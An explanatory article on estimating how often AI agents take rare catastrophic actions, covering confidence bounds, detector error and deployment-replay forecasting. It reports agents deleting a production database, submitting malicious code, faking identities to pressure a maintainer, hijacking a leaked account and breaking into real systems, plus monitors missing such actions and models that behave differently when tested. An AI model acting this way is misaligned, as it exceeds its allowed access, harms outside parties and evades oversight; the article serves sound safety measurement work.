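# Estimating how often an AI agent takes rare catastrophic actions when its test runs are correlated, adaptively chosen and recognisable as tests

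## Rates, confidence bounds and the meaning of zero observed failures

In an AI agent, a language model works through a task by writing and running code, calling outside services, reading the results and choosing its next step. Companies give such agents access to live systems, where a few of the actions an agent can take do damage that is hard or impossible to undo. It is difficult to estimate how often an agent takes these actions because the worst ones are usually so rare that an ordinary round of testing finds none. The tester then has to work out what zero observed failures implies about the true rate.

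In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had misinterpreted a routine task, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A single call to the cloud provider removed both the database and its backups, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports, and a 30-hour outage followed. The company recovered its data two days later. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, quotes the agent's later explanation to the founder that it had been trying to fix a credential mismatch and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Such an explanation is weak evidence about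 the cause. The deletion itself is not in doubt, but estimating how often agents do this also requires the number of comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong.

An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the end. Its *trajectory* is the full record of the agent's outputs, its tool calls and the environment's replies. The *event* is the harmful action whose frequency we want to estimate, such as "the agent deletes a production database without an instruction to do so". It is defined so that each trajectory either contains it or does not. A *detector*, which may be a person, a program or another model, reads the trajectory and labels it as containing the event or not. The *rate*, p, is the probability that an episode drawn from a stated population contains the event.

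A failure rate depends on both the agent and the set of episodes over which it is measured. The same coding agent might have a far higher rate over sessions in which it holds administrator credentials than over all the sessions its users start in a year. The *target population* is the set of episodes a claim is about, usually those of real use over a stated period.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n episodes independently from the target population, runs them, and finds no event. If the rate is p, each episode is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A rate of zero makes this outcome certain, but a small positive rate can make it very likely too. So the useful thing to ask is how large the rate could be before a clean sheet became surprising. Taking 5% as the mark of surprise, the tester solves

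(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

The exact solution is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the approximation 3/n is called the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when they reported zero deaths in a series of endoscopic operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. Changing the confidence level changes only the numerator, so the 99% bound is 4.6/n. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.7/n, because half of the 5% error probability is assigned to the lower end.

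The number 3/n is an *upper confidence bound*, computed so that it falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated studies. The 95% describes the procedure over many studies. It is not the probability that this particular agent's rate lies under the bound, which would require a prior opinion about the rate. The bound is also not a best guess of the rate. Suppose one agent can never delete a database and another does so once in 50,000 episodes on average. The second has an 82% chance of passing a 10,000-episode test with no deletion, and if it does, both agents get the same bound.

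That bound is 3 in 10,000. If users then run the agent for 10 million episodes, the expected number of deleted databases at that rate is 3,000. In general, n clean tests before N episodes of use give an upper bound of 3N/n expected events. Lowering that to one expected event takes 3N clean tests. In this example that is 30 million tests, three times the number of episodes in use, and no company tests on that scale.

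### Bounds when some failures appear

The same reasoning covers a count above zero. If the tester sees x events in n episodes, the upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer events would have only a 5% probability:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. This is the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, give it in the form that software uses, as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. The one-sided 95% bound is the 0.95 quantile, and setting x to zero returns the rule of three. For 10,000 episodes the bounds come out as follows.

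| Events seen in 10,000 episodes | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events at that rate in 10 million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 in 10,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 in 10,000 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 in 10,000 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0 in 10,000 | 17,000 |

The upper bound is nearly five times the observed proportion after one failure and 1.7 times after ten. The first failure raises the bound only from 3.0 to 4.7 failures over the same number of runs. It matters more at the lower end of the interval, because it rules out a rate of zero.

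In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues fix one prompt, sample a model's answer to it many times and use a classifier to label each answer harmful or harmless. This lets them bound an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one fixed prompt or task produces the event, rather than a rate over a population of tasks. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers when its sampling randomness was set lower. The lower bound stayed at zero because no number of harmless samples can exclude a probability of exactly zero. At a higher setting the model gave four harmful answers, and the interval jumped. During a run, the upper bound falls slowly between failures and jumps at each one. A tester who watches it and stops at a convenient low point no longer has a valid 95% bound.

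The Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach, is useless here. It is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, and when the count is zero the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval contains only zero. McGrath and Burke calculated how often a nominal 95% Wald interval from about 600 trials contains the true rate. It does so 45% of the time when the rate is 1 in 1,000, and only 5.8% of the time when the rate is 1 in 10,000. Those percentages are almost exactly the chances of seeing at least one event in 600 trials. When testers see no events, they report a rate of zero with apparent certainty.

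The Clopper–Pearson interval errs on the conservative side, which is better for a claim about safety. It contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, and usually more often. For a margin of error equal to 40% of the rate, it needs about 40% more trials than the Wald formula suggests.

### The cost of direct sampling

Estimating the rate itself, for instance to compare two versions of an agent, takes many more episodes than putting an upper bound on it. The standard error of an observed proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is close to 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of events, precision depends almost entirely on how many events the tester collects, and a relative error of 10% takes about 100 of them. At a rate of one in a million, 100 events means about 100 million episodes. If each episode lasted ten minutes,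 the total running time would be about 1,900 years, which could be divided among many machines.

Even this figure is lenient, because it takes "10% error" to mean one standard error. McGrath and Burke ask for a 95% confidence interval extending 10% of the rate either way, which multiplies the required number of trials by 1.96², to 380 million. They regard margins of up to half the rate as acceptable in practice, but even the widest of these requires 15 million trials.

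Showing that the rate lies below one in a million takes fewer episodes, 3 million, but none of them can contain a catastrophic action. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. If the true rate is ten times lower, the chance of seeing none is still only 74%. Such a study has a good chance of success only when the agent's true rate is well below the claimed limit.

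In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) describes a case where direct sampling fails because the tester can run the model only a billion times and the catastrophe has a probability below one in a billion. Hilton argues that rates this small still matter because they can rise steeply when the inputs change, so a behaviour nearly absent from today's tasks could become common in next year's.

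### How much a clean result should change one's mind

The rule of three lists the rates that a clean sheet leaves standing. It does not measure how strongly the result favours a safe agent over a dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes up that question by setting two hypotheses side by side: an elevated rate p, and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The probability of a clean sheet under the elevated rate, divided by its probability under the acceptable one, is the likelihood ratio

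Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the odds after the test, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them. With 520 trials, an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of half that, Λ₀ is 0.77. As p falls with n fixed, Λ₀ approaches 1, so observing zero failures in n trials provides less evidence about rarer harms.

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can change the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the *evidential ceiling*. For evidence of safety from a fixed set of tests, a result with no failures reaches this ceiling. If the result must multiply the odds that the agent has the elevated rate by τ or less, the smallest elevated rate for which N trials can suffice is about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this rate is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Below it, even 100,000 independent trials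 without a failure would not halve the odds that the agent has the elevated rate.

Halving the odds is a modest standard. At the boundary, an agent with the elevated rate would still produce a clean sheet a quarter of the time, and an agent with the acceptable rate half the time. Kaur derives τ from the stakes, as 1 divided by the product of the prior odds and the loss ratio, meaning the cost of deploying an unsafe system relative to the cost of a needless delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers the first mistake a hundred times worse needs τ = 0.01, and with 100,000 trials the boundary then rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁵. The often-quotable figure of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ thus belongs to one lenient choice of settings. Kaur's calculation of the clean trials needed at r = 0.5 shows how fast the requirements grow:

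| Standard for a clean result | Rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Has under 5% probability at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Rescoring the same results cannot raise the ceiling, but changing what counts as an event can help. A broader definition, such as one that includes attempted deletions as well as completed ones, has a higher rate and may clear the boundary. A test procedure that separates safe from unsafe agents more sharply can also help. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 passive prompts at a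 rate of 1 in 1,000. But the whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many probes it contains, and evaluators have to measure both success rates. A failed campaign provides no evidence if such campaigns succeed equally often against safe and unsafe systems.

One failure in n trials gives a likelihood ratio of (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹ for a failure rate of p against rp. For very rare harms this approaches 1/r, which doubles the odds when r is 0.5. Kaur finds that one failure and zero failures shift the log-odds by equal amounts, in opposite directions, when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)). For r = 0.5, that rate is 1.33 × 10⁻³ with 520 trials and 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ with 100,000. At lower rates, one failure shifts the log-odds more than zero failures do, by a factor of about 26 at a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 520 trials.

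Above the crossing rate, a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur notes that at a rate of 1 in 100, 520 trials without a failure carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But at that rate an elevated-risk agent should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. If the dispute is whether the agent can take the action at all, one confirmed and reproducible failure settles it, while a run with no failures is barely relevant.

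Kaur then compares the sizes of eight widely used evaluation suites with these requirements. A trial in these suites is a prompt, not an agent episode, and the suites range from 250 prompts (XSTest) to 2,100 (a subset of SafetyBench). Seven of the eight are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures. None is large enough to meet that standard for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that rate has a 59% chance of showing no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench and a 73% chance on the 313 of StrongREJECT. If a model shows no failures, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 1 in 174 for AdvBench and 1 in 701 for the SafetyBench subset.

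Comparing two models takes even more prompts. None of the eight suites has an 80% chance of detecting that one model's harm rate is half of another's when the higher rate is 1 in 100. That would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates, so it does not rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output. XSTest's 250 prompts check for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit does show that a few hundred prompts are far too few to reliably detect an event expected once in 100,000 episodes or less often.

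### The assumptions behind 3/n

All of these figures, from the rule of three to Kaur's boundary, assume independent episodes, which agent tests seldom provide. A tester typically writes a limited number of tasks and runs each many times, and if the event depends mostly on the task, the repeats add little evidence. Kaur points to the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four failures among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. In one of the four, about half of the responses went wrong. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent trials would overstate the evidence, and so would treating tasks as random draws when a tester chose them based on earlier results.

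The formula also assumes that the tasks come from the target population. Kaur argues that if the event occurs only in situations that almost never arise in the tests but often arise in real use, a test with no failures puts no limit on the rate in real use. The PocketOS agent reportedly went wrong over a credential mismatch, which would never have come up in a test set where credentials always work.

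The 3/n bound assumes that the detector catches every catastrophic action in the n episodes, but a destructive command in a long trajectory is easy to miss. If the detector misses half of all events, independently of everything else, the upper bound after zero detected failures rises to 6/n.

Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, then behaves completely differently. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model would probably detect the inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested. Such a model could pass any number of test episodes, which would lower 3/n without changing its failure rate in 2032.

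## Defining, counting and detecting the harmful action

A bound such as 3/n assumes that the events and episodes have already been counted. Somebody first has to decide what an agent must do for an episode to count as a failure, and then find those episodes among thousands or millions of long, mostly uneventful transcripts. Reasonable people can make these decisions differently and arrive at rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 illustrate the problem. In both, agents taking a security test attacked real people or companies.

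### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, was running agents on a cyber range, a simulated network that the agent must break into to find a hidden piece of data. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. Staff then reviewed every run and, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

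Accounts differ on whether the agents faced one challenge or two. AISI first refers to a challenge run 122 times, and later to seven models tested on an existing range and a new one. Its technical paper, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, describes two challenges. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, by the risk-analysis company Chaos Labs, says these were two versions of the same range. The 122 runs therefore cover at most two closely related tasks, a very small sample of what people ask agents to do.

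The same count gives quite different rates depending on the denominator. The number of messages below comes from Chaos Labs, and the nine affected runs of Mythos 5 come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions per message | 19 in 212,840 | 1 in 11,200 |
| Unsanctioned actions per run | 19 in 122 | 0.16 |
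| Runs with at least one, all models | 10 in 122 | 8.2% |
| Runs with at least one, Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 | 20.9% |
| Runs with at least one, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 in 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs with at least one, the other five models | 0 in 44 | 0% (95% upper bound 6.6%) |

The rate per action is the least reliable of these. It uses messages as a stand-in for actions, but some messages may be replies from the environment. The numerator also depends on a judgement about what counts as one action. Chaos Labs reports that in one run Mythos 5 created 145 code repositories, 33 releases, four public snippets and four organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub, which could be counted as 186 actions or as one. AISI warns that its 19 cases were not separate incidents and that most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity. Counting the runs that contain any unsanctioned action avoids this difficulty.

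The 8.2% is an average across models, weighted by how many runs AISI gave each one. With equal numbers of runs and the same rate for each model, it would have been 3.4%. The 20.9% for Mythos 5 is an imprecise estimate for a single model, with a two-sided 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. That interval assumes independent runs, but some runs affected others. One agent left an access token in public, agents in other runs found it, and GPT-5.6 Sol took over the account. The five models with no recorded harmful actions had fewer than nine runs each on average, and even nine runs without a harmful action are compatible with a rate of 28%.

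None of these figures is a deployment rate. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and the task was to attack something. In several runs an error in the prompt ruled out the intended route, leaving the agent no permitted way to reach the goal, although AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which cut short whatever was still in progress. The evaluation also came under scrutiny because something had gone wrong in it, and a rate computed from the one evaluation with a known incident will overstate the rate over all similar evaluations. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for this reason and does not claim to know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

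### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Two days after the alert at AISI, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of its own security tests. The company's staff had searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

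Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 2.1 per 100,000, with a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000. However, one of the incidents consisted of four runs that all attacked the same company because it shared a name with the fictional target. Counting affected runs instead gives six, or 4.3 per 100,000, with an interval from 1.6 to 9.3. Neither interval is quite right. The second treats the four runs as independent, although they had a common cause. The first merges those four runs in the numerator but still counts every run separately in the denominator.

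In September Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff came across them while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security and the logs of helper agents. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than six in 141,006. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts to the denominator, not because any model had become safer. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed any sign of internet access. Dividing only by runs on the misconfigured machines would give a higher rate than either.

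AISI's 8.2% and Anthropic's rate of a few per 100,000 also count different events. AISI counted actions outside the permitted scope, whether or not they succeeded, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. If AISI had counted only actions that led to known harm, its total would have been zero, because a human maintainer refused the malicious code. Counting only known harm is reasonable for forecasting damage, but it is a poor measure of what the agent is disposed to do, because it leaves out attempts that someone else stopped.

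It is best to define the harmful action without referring to the agent's beliefs. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models repeatedly described the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. By September its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. They regretted having made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. If the event had been defined as "knowingly attacks a real system", several runs might have changed label within six weeks. The definition "attempts to log in to a machine outside the exercise network" would have given the same label both times, and a program can check most of it from network logs.

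### From steps to episodes, hours and users

Agents act in steps, so a tester might estimate the risk per step and work up to the episode. Let hₜ be the *hazard* at step t, the probability that the event happens there given that it has not happened earlier. An episode of T steps is clean only if every step is, and so

p = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − h_T).

If the hazard is h at every step of every episode, this becomes 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, which is close to hT when hT is small. A hazard of one in a million per step gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

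This shortcut overstates the rate when harmful actions cluster in the same runs. Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in its 43 runs at AISI, or 0.40 per run. If these actions had been spread randomly across the runs, about 1 − e^(−0.40) = 33% of the runs, or 14, would have contained at least one, but only nine did. One harmful action can lead to another, since an agent that has created a fake identity will probably use it.

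The discrepancy can be much larger for rarer events. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 puts the agent in a situation with a 1% hazard at every step, and that the other 999 carry no risk. The average hazard at the start is 1 in 100,000 per step, so the shortcut gives a rate of 1% over 1,000 steps. The true rate is 0.1%, because only one episode in 1,000 can include the harmful action.

The more dangerous error is to test with short episodes and assume that the hazard stays the same in long ones. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its permitted target before it came across the real company and attacked it. A test that cut episodes off at 1,000 actions would have recorded this run as clean. Another model kept to its task and looked elsewhere only after an automatic timer shut down the target machine at 24 hours, which would not have happened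 in any number of two-hour episodes.

The same arithmetic applies to how long an agent continues once it has started. That second model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, for up to ten actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions. If its decisions are instead strongly correlated, so that once it has justified continuing it keeps doing so, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

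A rate per agent-hour puts long and short episodes on one scale, but it also assumes a steady hazard. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so their comparison with ten-minute coding sessions would look very different per run than per hour.

Rates per user also depend on how the risk is spread across users. At 1 event in 100,000 episodes, a user who starts 2,000 episodes a year has a 2% chance of at least one event that year if the risk is spread evenly. If the same overall rate per episode comes entirely from the 1% of users who give their agents administrator credentials, each of them has an 86% chance and everyone else has none.

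### One prompt, all tasks or the worst task

Write q(t) for the elicitation probability of task t and w(t) for the share of the target population that the task makes up. The rate is then the weighted average

p = Σ w(t) q(t).

Suppose an agent faces 10,000 equally common tasks, and takes the harmful action 80% of the time on one of them and never on the others. Its overall rate is 8 in 100,000, but the elicitation probability of its worst task is 80%. A tester who picks one task and runs it a million times will almost certainly pick a harmless one and get a very tight bound around zero, which is correct for that task but doesn't apply to the other 9,999.

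Anthropic's September experiments come close to the opposite extreme. Its researchers built simulated security challenges that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and had another model run the environment and try to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that a fixed environment would probably give lower figures, and that it does not know how often such conditions arise in real use, which is w(t). If one session in 100,000 met these conditions, the scenario would add 0.8 events per 100,000 sessions to the rate of Mythos 5, and if one in 1,000 did, it would add 82.

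Random sampling can bound the average elicitation probability across tasks but not the highest, because the sample may not include the worst task. It can, however, bound the share of bad tasks. If a tester draws 300 tasks at random, runs each 30 times and sees no event, then tasks with an elicitation probability of 10% or more make up at most about 1% of the population. An attacker could still find one of those tasks, or one could come up by chance. A claim about misuse therefore usually needs a deliberate search for bad tasks, while a claim about accidents in ordinary use needs an estimate of the average.

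### False alarms

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and a tester has a million episodes, ten of which contain the event. The detector's *sensitivity*, the share of episodes containing the event that it flags, is 80%. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless episodes that it flags, is 0.1%. It will flag about 8 of the ten real events and about 1,000 harmless episodes. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is real, and reporting the flag rate as the failure rate would overstate the failure rate by a factor of about 100.

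Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests. If s is the sensitivity, f the false alarm rate and g the share of episodes flagged, then g = ps + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

p = (g − f)/(s − f).

The formula works well for common conditions but badly for an action this rare. Chance alone moves the number of false flags by about 32 either way, which is four times the number of true flags, so the corrected rate of 1 in 100,000 has a standard error of 4 in 100,000. The tester also has to know the false alarm rate f almost exactly. If the tester believes f is 0.10% but it is really 0.11%, the formula returns 14 in 100,000. If f is really 0.09%, the formula returns a negative number.

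Having people read the flagged episodes is much better. At twenty minutes each, 1,008 flagged episodes take one person about two months. If the readers make no mistakes, they confirm 8 events, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives the correct total of 10. Dividing the 95% upper bound of 14.4 events by 0.8 gives 18, or a rate of 1.8 in 100,000.

Larger collections need a second automatic stage before people read any transcripts. In Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, a first pass that used little compute searched for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Even a 0.1% false alarm rate at the second stage would have left staff with 9,200 transcripts to read.

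Each stage also misses some events. Two stages that each catch 90% of what reaches them together catch 81%, and no later stage can recover an episode that an earlier one discarded. Anthropic's July search missed its fourth incident before any labelling began, because the relevant transcripts never entered the search. A tester who measures sensitivity only on the episodes that reach the detector will not count such losses.

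The later scan found all four known incidents again. This is only partly reassuring, because a scan that catches half of all incidents would catch all four about 6% of the time, and the people who ran this one already knew what those four looked like.

### Misses and the floor on the bound

Dividing by the detector's sensitivity requires an estimate of it. A tester can get one by planting episodes that contain the event and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 48 of 60, the estimated sensitivity is 80% and the 95% lower limit is about 70%. With no confirmed events in a million episodes, the upper bound becomes 3/(0.7 × 1,000,000), or 4.3 per million. This bound is reliable if the planted events are as easy to spot as real ones, but they may not be, because testers plant the failures they have thought of.

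The alternative, which makes no such assumption, is to draw unflagged episodes at random and have people read them. If they read 3,000 and find no events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of unflagged episodes that contain the event. With about 999,000 unflagged episodes, that bound allows for about 1,000 missed events, when the true number is two.

The upper bound on the overall rate can never be lower than this allowance for misses, however carefully people check the flags and however many more episodes are screened automatically. The allowance is 1 in 1,000, the same bound the tester would have got by reading 3,000 random episodes without a detector. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, people would have to read 300,000 unflagged episodes.

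Most detectors produce a suspicion score as well as a flag, and reading the highest-scoring unflagged episodes first is a good way to find missed events. Whether this also lowers the bound depends on what the tester is willing to assume about the score. Suppose people read 3,000 episodes chosen at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones and find no missed events. That limits the misses among those 10,000 to about 10, but without an assumption about the score, it doesn't limit the misses among the 989,000 lower-scoring episodes.

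If the tester assumes only that misses are no more common among low scores than among high ones, the limit for the lower group is again 0.1%, which is no improvement on random reading. If misses are at least 100 times rarer among low scores, the lower group can contain at most another 10, and the bound falls to about 2 in 100,000. All of this gain depends on the factor of 100, which the tester has to estimate from known events. The estimate will be badly wrong if the worst episodes get low scores from the detector.

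Anthropic found an example when it ran one of its existing monitors, a prompted Claude Opus 4.8 followed by a second filter, on its own incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying, which it would probably have missed. In that incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry from which most Python software is installed, while repeatedly describing the registry as simulated in its written reasoning. When that reasoning was removed from the monitor's input, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Sensitivity measured on Opus 4.7's attack would therefore not have predicted the monitor's sensitivity to Mythos 5's.

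The choice of unit also matters for detectors. If the 1% applies to the whole run of about 1,900 actions, the monitor raised about 19 flags, and a rule that sends any run with at least one flag for human review would have caught it. But the rule would also send reviewers too many harmless runs to read, because at a false alarm rate of 0.1% per action, a harmless run of that length has an 85% chance of at least one flag.

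### Judges that make the same mistakes

Human reading is expensive, so testers can save money by asking several models, or one model several times, and combining the answers. If two judges each miss 20% of events, both miss 4% when their misses are independent, but a share of 0.04 + 0.16ρ when their misses have a correlation of ρ. At a correlation of one half, that share is 12%, three times what a tester who assumed independence would expect.

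Anthropic's replays give some idea of how strong the correlation can be when judges read the same material. One of its models spent a long stretch of its run working out whether the internet it could reach was real, which a judge of these incidents also has to decide. The model wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and when researchers replayed that stretch, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. A majority vote of eleven such replays would be wrong even more often, about 97% of the time.

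Asking the same model again about the same action also adds little, because its answers are highly correlated. Anthropic made this point about repeatedly asking Mythos 5 whether its actions were doing harm.

Different detectors can share false alarms as well. Anthropic ran three versions of its filter against cyber misuse on the transcripts. All three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Each also flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Their agreement is weak evidence that something went wrong, because they would have agreed just as firmly about a run in which the agent never left the exercise. Using a judge from another company may not help much either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi,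 Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI incident with models from several providers and found similar faulty justifications.

Changing what the judge reads seems to matter more than adding judges. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each output from the package incident in isolation, labelled 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

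But a judge that cannot see the agent's reasoning can miss harmful actions. In the incident where the model stopped of its own accord, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written about the harm it had caused. The commands and their results alone did not trigger it. Two judges, one that reads the reasoning and one that does not, would together probably have caught all three of the incidents that Anthropic tested. Three incidents are too few to show how often both judges would miss the same event, so a tester who relies on such a pair should plant known events and count how many both miss.

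## Drawing test tasks that resemble real use

A bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the tasks. Let v(t) be task t's share of the test episodes, and let w(t) and q(t) be, as before, its share of real use and its elicitation probability. Testing puts a bound on Σ v(t) q(t), but the claim is about Σ w(t) q(t). If no task is more than R times as common in real use as in the tests, then

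Σ w(t) q(t) ≤ R × Σ v(t) q(t),

so the tester has to multiply the bound by R. For a task that never comes up in the tests, R is infinite. If such tasks make up 1% of real use, the agent could fail on every one of them without a single failure in testing, and no number of clean episodes brings the bound below 1%.

The simplest way to keep R near 1 is to take the tasks from real use. A new model has no users before its release, so the tasks can come from use of the model it replaces.

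### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) turned this idea into a forecasting method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, keep each conversation up to that message (the *prefix*), and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers then set a fixed grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that the grader flags is their forecast for real use. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

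A wrong forecast reveals a fault in the sampling or the replay, but not in the detector. A grader that misses half of all cases does so both before and after release, so the forecast still looks accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. The forecasts therefore don't cover tasks such as editing an uploaded spreadsheet.

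For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 categories, from hate and sexual content to lying about the results of a tool call. None is a catastrophic action, and the real rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Because these rates are per reply, the chance of at least one event in a ten-reply conversation can be up to ten times higher.

Freezing the forecast was difficult. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected errors in two of the comparison figures, which made their method look worse. The p-value for beating OpenAI's usual tests was 0.135 in the first version, 0.006 in the second and 0.047 after the corrections. They advise against treating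 the last result as confirmation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests consist of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on disallowed content, in categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual tests in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the usual tests were on extremist content, where no model gave an unsafe answer to the test prompts, so the tests could not indicate a direction. When smaller changes were included, the replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

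Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how good the forecasts were, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others in every release. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes each category keeps its GPT-5.2 rate.

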